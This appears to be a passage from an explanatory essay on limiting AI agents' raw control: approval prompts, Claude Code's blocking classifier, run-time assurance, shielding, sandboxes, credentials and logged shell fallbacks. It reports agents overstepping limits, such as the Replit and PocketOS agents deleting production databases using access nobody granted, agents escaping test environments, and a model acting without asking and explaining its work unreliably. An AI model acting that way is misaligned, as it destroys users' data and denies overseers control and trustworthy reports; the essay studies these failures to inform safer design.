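People seem to review plans more carefully than single permission requests, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of the single requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been turned down over taste or design instead of safety, but a plan at least gives users something they can judge. This favours having users approve named steps, which a skill library supplies and a shell does not.

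Human approval works even less well for a robot, because nobody can approve 500 torque commands a second. A person could only approve a whole period of torque control.

Screen control has a similar problem. Claude's desktop app asks for permission once for each application, so a user who approves an accounting program has approved every button in it. Anthropic also warns that clicking a link in an approved email program may open Chrome, even if the user never approved it. The company can stop Claude from seeing the new window but can't stop the link from opening.

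### Automatic approval

Anthropic has since moved most of these decisions to a classifier, which checks each call and blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The company made this the default for individual and Team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow.

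The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to just under 90%.

This is a large improvement over the testers, but it only makes harm less likely and doesn't rule out any particular effect. About one in nine dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

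The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. Only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, so the models' own judgement provided nearly all of the protection. Automatic review made more difference with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where it cut successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has updated its reviewer since the test.

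### Limits beneath the planner

A lower-level limit can rule out some effects whatever the planner commands. One of the clearest designs is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s. It pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simple verified one, and a monitor switches between them.

Let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the machine's next state when it is in state *x* and receives command *u*, and let *b*(*x*) be the simple controller's command. Engineers look for a set *R* of safe states with the property that

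*f*(*x*, *b*(*x*)) is in *R* for every *x* in *R*.

In each control cycle, the monitor passes on the advanced controller's command *u* if *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*. Otherwise it sends *b*(*x*). By induction, a machine that starts in *R* stays in *R*. The stronger review of skills in the safety argument uses the same induction, but it requires engineers to prove the property for every skill, while here they prove it once, for the simple controller.

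Suppose the kitchen robot must not hit a glass cabinet door, and its simple controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From a speed of 1 metre per second, the hand needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every hundredth of a second, the hand moves about a centimetre between checks, so braking has to start about 26 centimetres from the glass. At half the speed, 7 centimetres is enough. The planner can still work close to the door if it moves the hand slowly.

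Engineers call this general approach *run-time assurance*. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have such a system, which takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground but doesn't stop a pilot from flying to the wrong place.

*Shielding* applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Engineers write a safety rule in formal logic and build a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then works out which actions could make a violation unavoidable, and the shield removes or replaces them while the agent learns and acts.

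The corridor robot shows why the algorithm has to look ahead. The robot may cross cell 8 but must not stop there. If it is in cell 7 with enough battery for only one more move, moving to cell 8 would strand it there. A filter that blocks only the "stop" command would allow this move, but a shield whose model includes the battery would block it.

Both methods depend on the engineers' model of the machine. If grease on the robot's brakes doubles its stopping distance, the monitor will act too late.

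#### Containers and credentials

For software, the usual limits are isolated containers and restricted credentials. A container gives the agent's commands their own files and restricts which parts of the network they can reach. Credentials are checked by the service the agent logs into, so an agent with a read-only login to the project tracker cannot delete an issue, whatever command it types.

The protection is stronger if the agent never holds the key. A separate program can keep the key outside the container and attach it only to permitted requests. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) recommends tool servers partly because an agent with an ordinary shell can read passwords from configuration files and environment variables. The paper compares the two by argument rather than experiment, and it assumes an unrestricted shell on the user's own machine. A container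 or a permission prompt would therefore reduce some of the problems it counts against shells.

Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. For example, a container without network access stops the agent from downloading a code library it needs. The developer then faces the same choice as with a missing skill, and may widen the limit a little each time.

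Some agents have escaped their test environments, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) warns against relying on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now also runs its research models in virtual machines, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and monitors what the models do.

### Permitted actions with the wrong meaning

Limits of this kind restrict quantities and resources, such as speeds, forces, files and network addresses. They allow any action that stays within them, whatever its consequences. A robot arm may use the same joint angles, speeds and forces to pour drain cleaner into a drinking glass as it does to pour water, so no limit on the joints can forbid one and allow the other.

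The four-skill kitchen robot could not deliberately pour, because nobody gave it a skill for tilting a container. A developer can easily impose this kind of restriction by leaving a skill out of the library, but it is very hard to restore once the planner controls torque. The developer could add a camera that recognises drain cleaner, but would then depend on another learned component being right.

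The office agent has the same problem. If its login lets it post in the company chat, it can post everyone's salary in a channel that the whole firm reads, because neither the container nor the login restricts what a message contains. A typed tool for sending messages has this weakness too, but adding a shell removes more protection where the library was narrow. For example, if the library's only payroll tool reported the date of the next payment, the agent could not have used the library to look up salaries.

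Developers also have to check which limits still apply in raw mode, as Universal Robots' warning about bypassed compliance features suggests.

### Accidents with broad access

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business for software founders, even though the user had told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive then announced a lower-level limit, the automatic separation of development databases from live ones.

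A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Raj reports the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential error during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file to send one request to the hosting company, Railway. The request deleted the live database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, without a confirmation step.

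Landymore cautions in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database* that Crane relied heavily on the agent's own explanation of what went wrong. Railway later restored the data.

Somebody at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it allowed far more. If the agent had been given two tools, "add domain" and "remove domain", with the token stored outside its reach, it could not have used that token to delete the volume. A token limited to domains would also have prevented this, and the agent could have kept its shell. The project's configuration also contained explicit safety rules, but they did not stop the agent.

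These accidents show how much damage one permitted command can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often such accidents happen, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Neither agent was a restricted planner with a fallback added later, but such a planner would face the same risk once it had a shell and a token with excessive permissions.

### Opening the fallback for one task

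The logged-task arrangement keeps raw control away from the planner most of the time. Suppose the office agent has to convert 300 old documents and no tool can read their format. An employee opens a shell for that job, and the system gives the agent a container with copies of the documents and no logins to other systems. When the job ends, the system saves the log and deletes the container.

Deleting the container matters because a process that the agent starts during the conversion could still be running after the shell has closed. Malik and colleagues point out that background processes, environment variables and the working directory persist from one command to the next.

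The log should also be stored where the agent cannot edit it. Malik and colleagues consider ordinary shell history too unreliable for an audit, whereas a tool server can record who made each call, when, and what it returned. A developer can get the same fields for a shell by wrapping it in one typed tool that requires a task number. This makes the record easy to search, but it doesn't make the commands easier to read.

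A technician might let the kitchen robot use torque control to free a stuck drawer, with a force limit enforced at a lower level. The owner would learn more from a camera recording than from the torque log, and the technician should check the kitchen before the robot resumes its ordinary skills.

The developer can also use the log to expand the library. If employees keep opening the shell to convert the same kind of document, the developer can turn the working commands into a reviewed tool. But this arrangement is slow for urgent or unusual requests, and an employee who opens the shell fifty times a day will probably stop thinking about it, as Claude Code's users seem to have done.

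### From last resort to main route

A fallback meant for rare cases can end up handling common ones. When Mak and colleagues offered agents both interfaces, the agents used the shell for ordinary work. Vercel removed most of its agent's tools once a shell could replace them.

Upkeep gives developers another reason to let this happen. In the model of an office agent with 100,000 requests a year, the developer who ruled out raw control built 408 skills. Suppose each skill costs $100 a year to maintain as the services behind it change.

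| What handles a request without a skill | Cost per request | Uses a year that justify upkeep | Skills kept | Requests outside the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $20 | More than 5 | 408 | 33% |
| Raw control | $2 | More than 50 | 204 | 40% |
| Safer raw control | $0.50 | More than 200 | 51 | 54% |

In the last row, better models or automatic review have cut the expected cost of accidents to 50 cents per task, and the fallback handles more than half of all requests. Making raw control safer therefore gives the developer less reason to maintain the library. The calculation leaves out harm to other people, and including it would justify keeping more skills.

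Claude Code's settings show restrictions on raw control weakening in this way. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The company counts 5% that allowed any command and another 43% that allowed a whole interpreter, such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. The classifier mode ignores the broadest rules when it is on.

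Claude Code had a shell from the start, so these figures do not show anyone abandoning a skill library. Claude's desktop app still uses connectors first because they are faster and more reliable, so a library can stay in use even when it no longer restricts the planner. The most useful evidence would be the monthly share of an assistant's actions that go through raw control, but this does not seem to be public for any of the large products.

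### Developers who accepted a cost

Microsoft has proposed that its models stop where a fallback would continue. In September 2026, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house MAI models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task if completing it would break a rule in the code. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* adds that any violation would count as a failure. If Microsoft also scores its training runs this way, a model will gain nothing by breaking a rule to finish a task.

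The draft rules apply directly to the PocketOS accident. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), they require models to stay within the authorised scope, to use only the access a task needs, and not to escalate access or bypass restrictions. An agent that followed them would have reported the credential error and stopped.

NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft also accepts some loss of capability, generality or autonomy in exchange for control. This contradicts the simplest version of the argument from competition, in which no large developer would give up performance for a restriction. So far this is a stated intention. Microsoft calls its code of conduct a "north star" rather than a guarantee. It had not trained any model on the code when it published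 the draft, and it planned to use a revised version from 2027.

The code also wouldn't rule out a raw-control fallback. If a customer authorises a shell, the model stays within its scope by using it. The protection would come from the model's training, which the safety argument for skill libraries does not rely on.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a release planned for October. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

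Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. Unreliable explanations weaken the readable record in practice, because many users read an agent's summary and never open the log.

The same model was less likely to give up before finishing a task, which customers want. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still let it push through obstacles. OpenAI held the model back anyway, and acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow releases. The delay was fairly short, as the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

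Neither company responded by taking shells or screen control away from its agents. Both are trying to make models that can be trusted with raw control, so their restraint is weaker evidence that a large developer would go back to a closed library.
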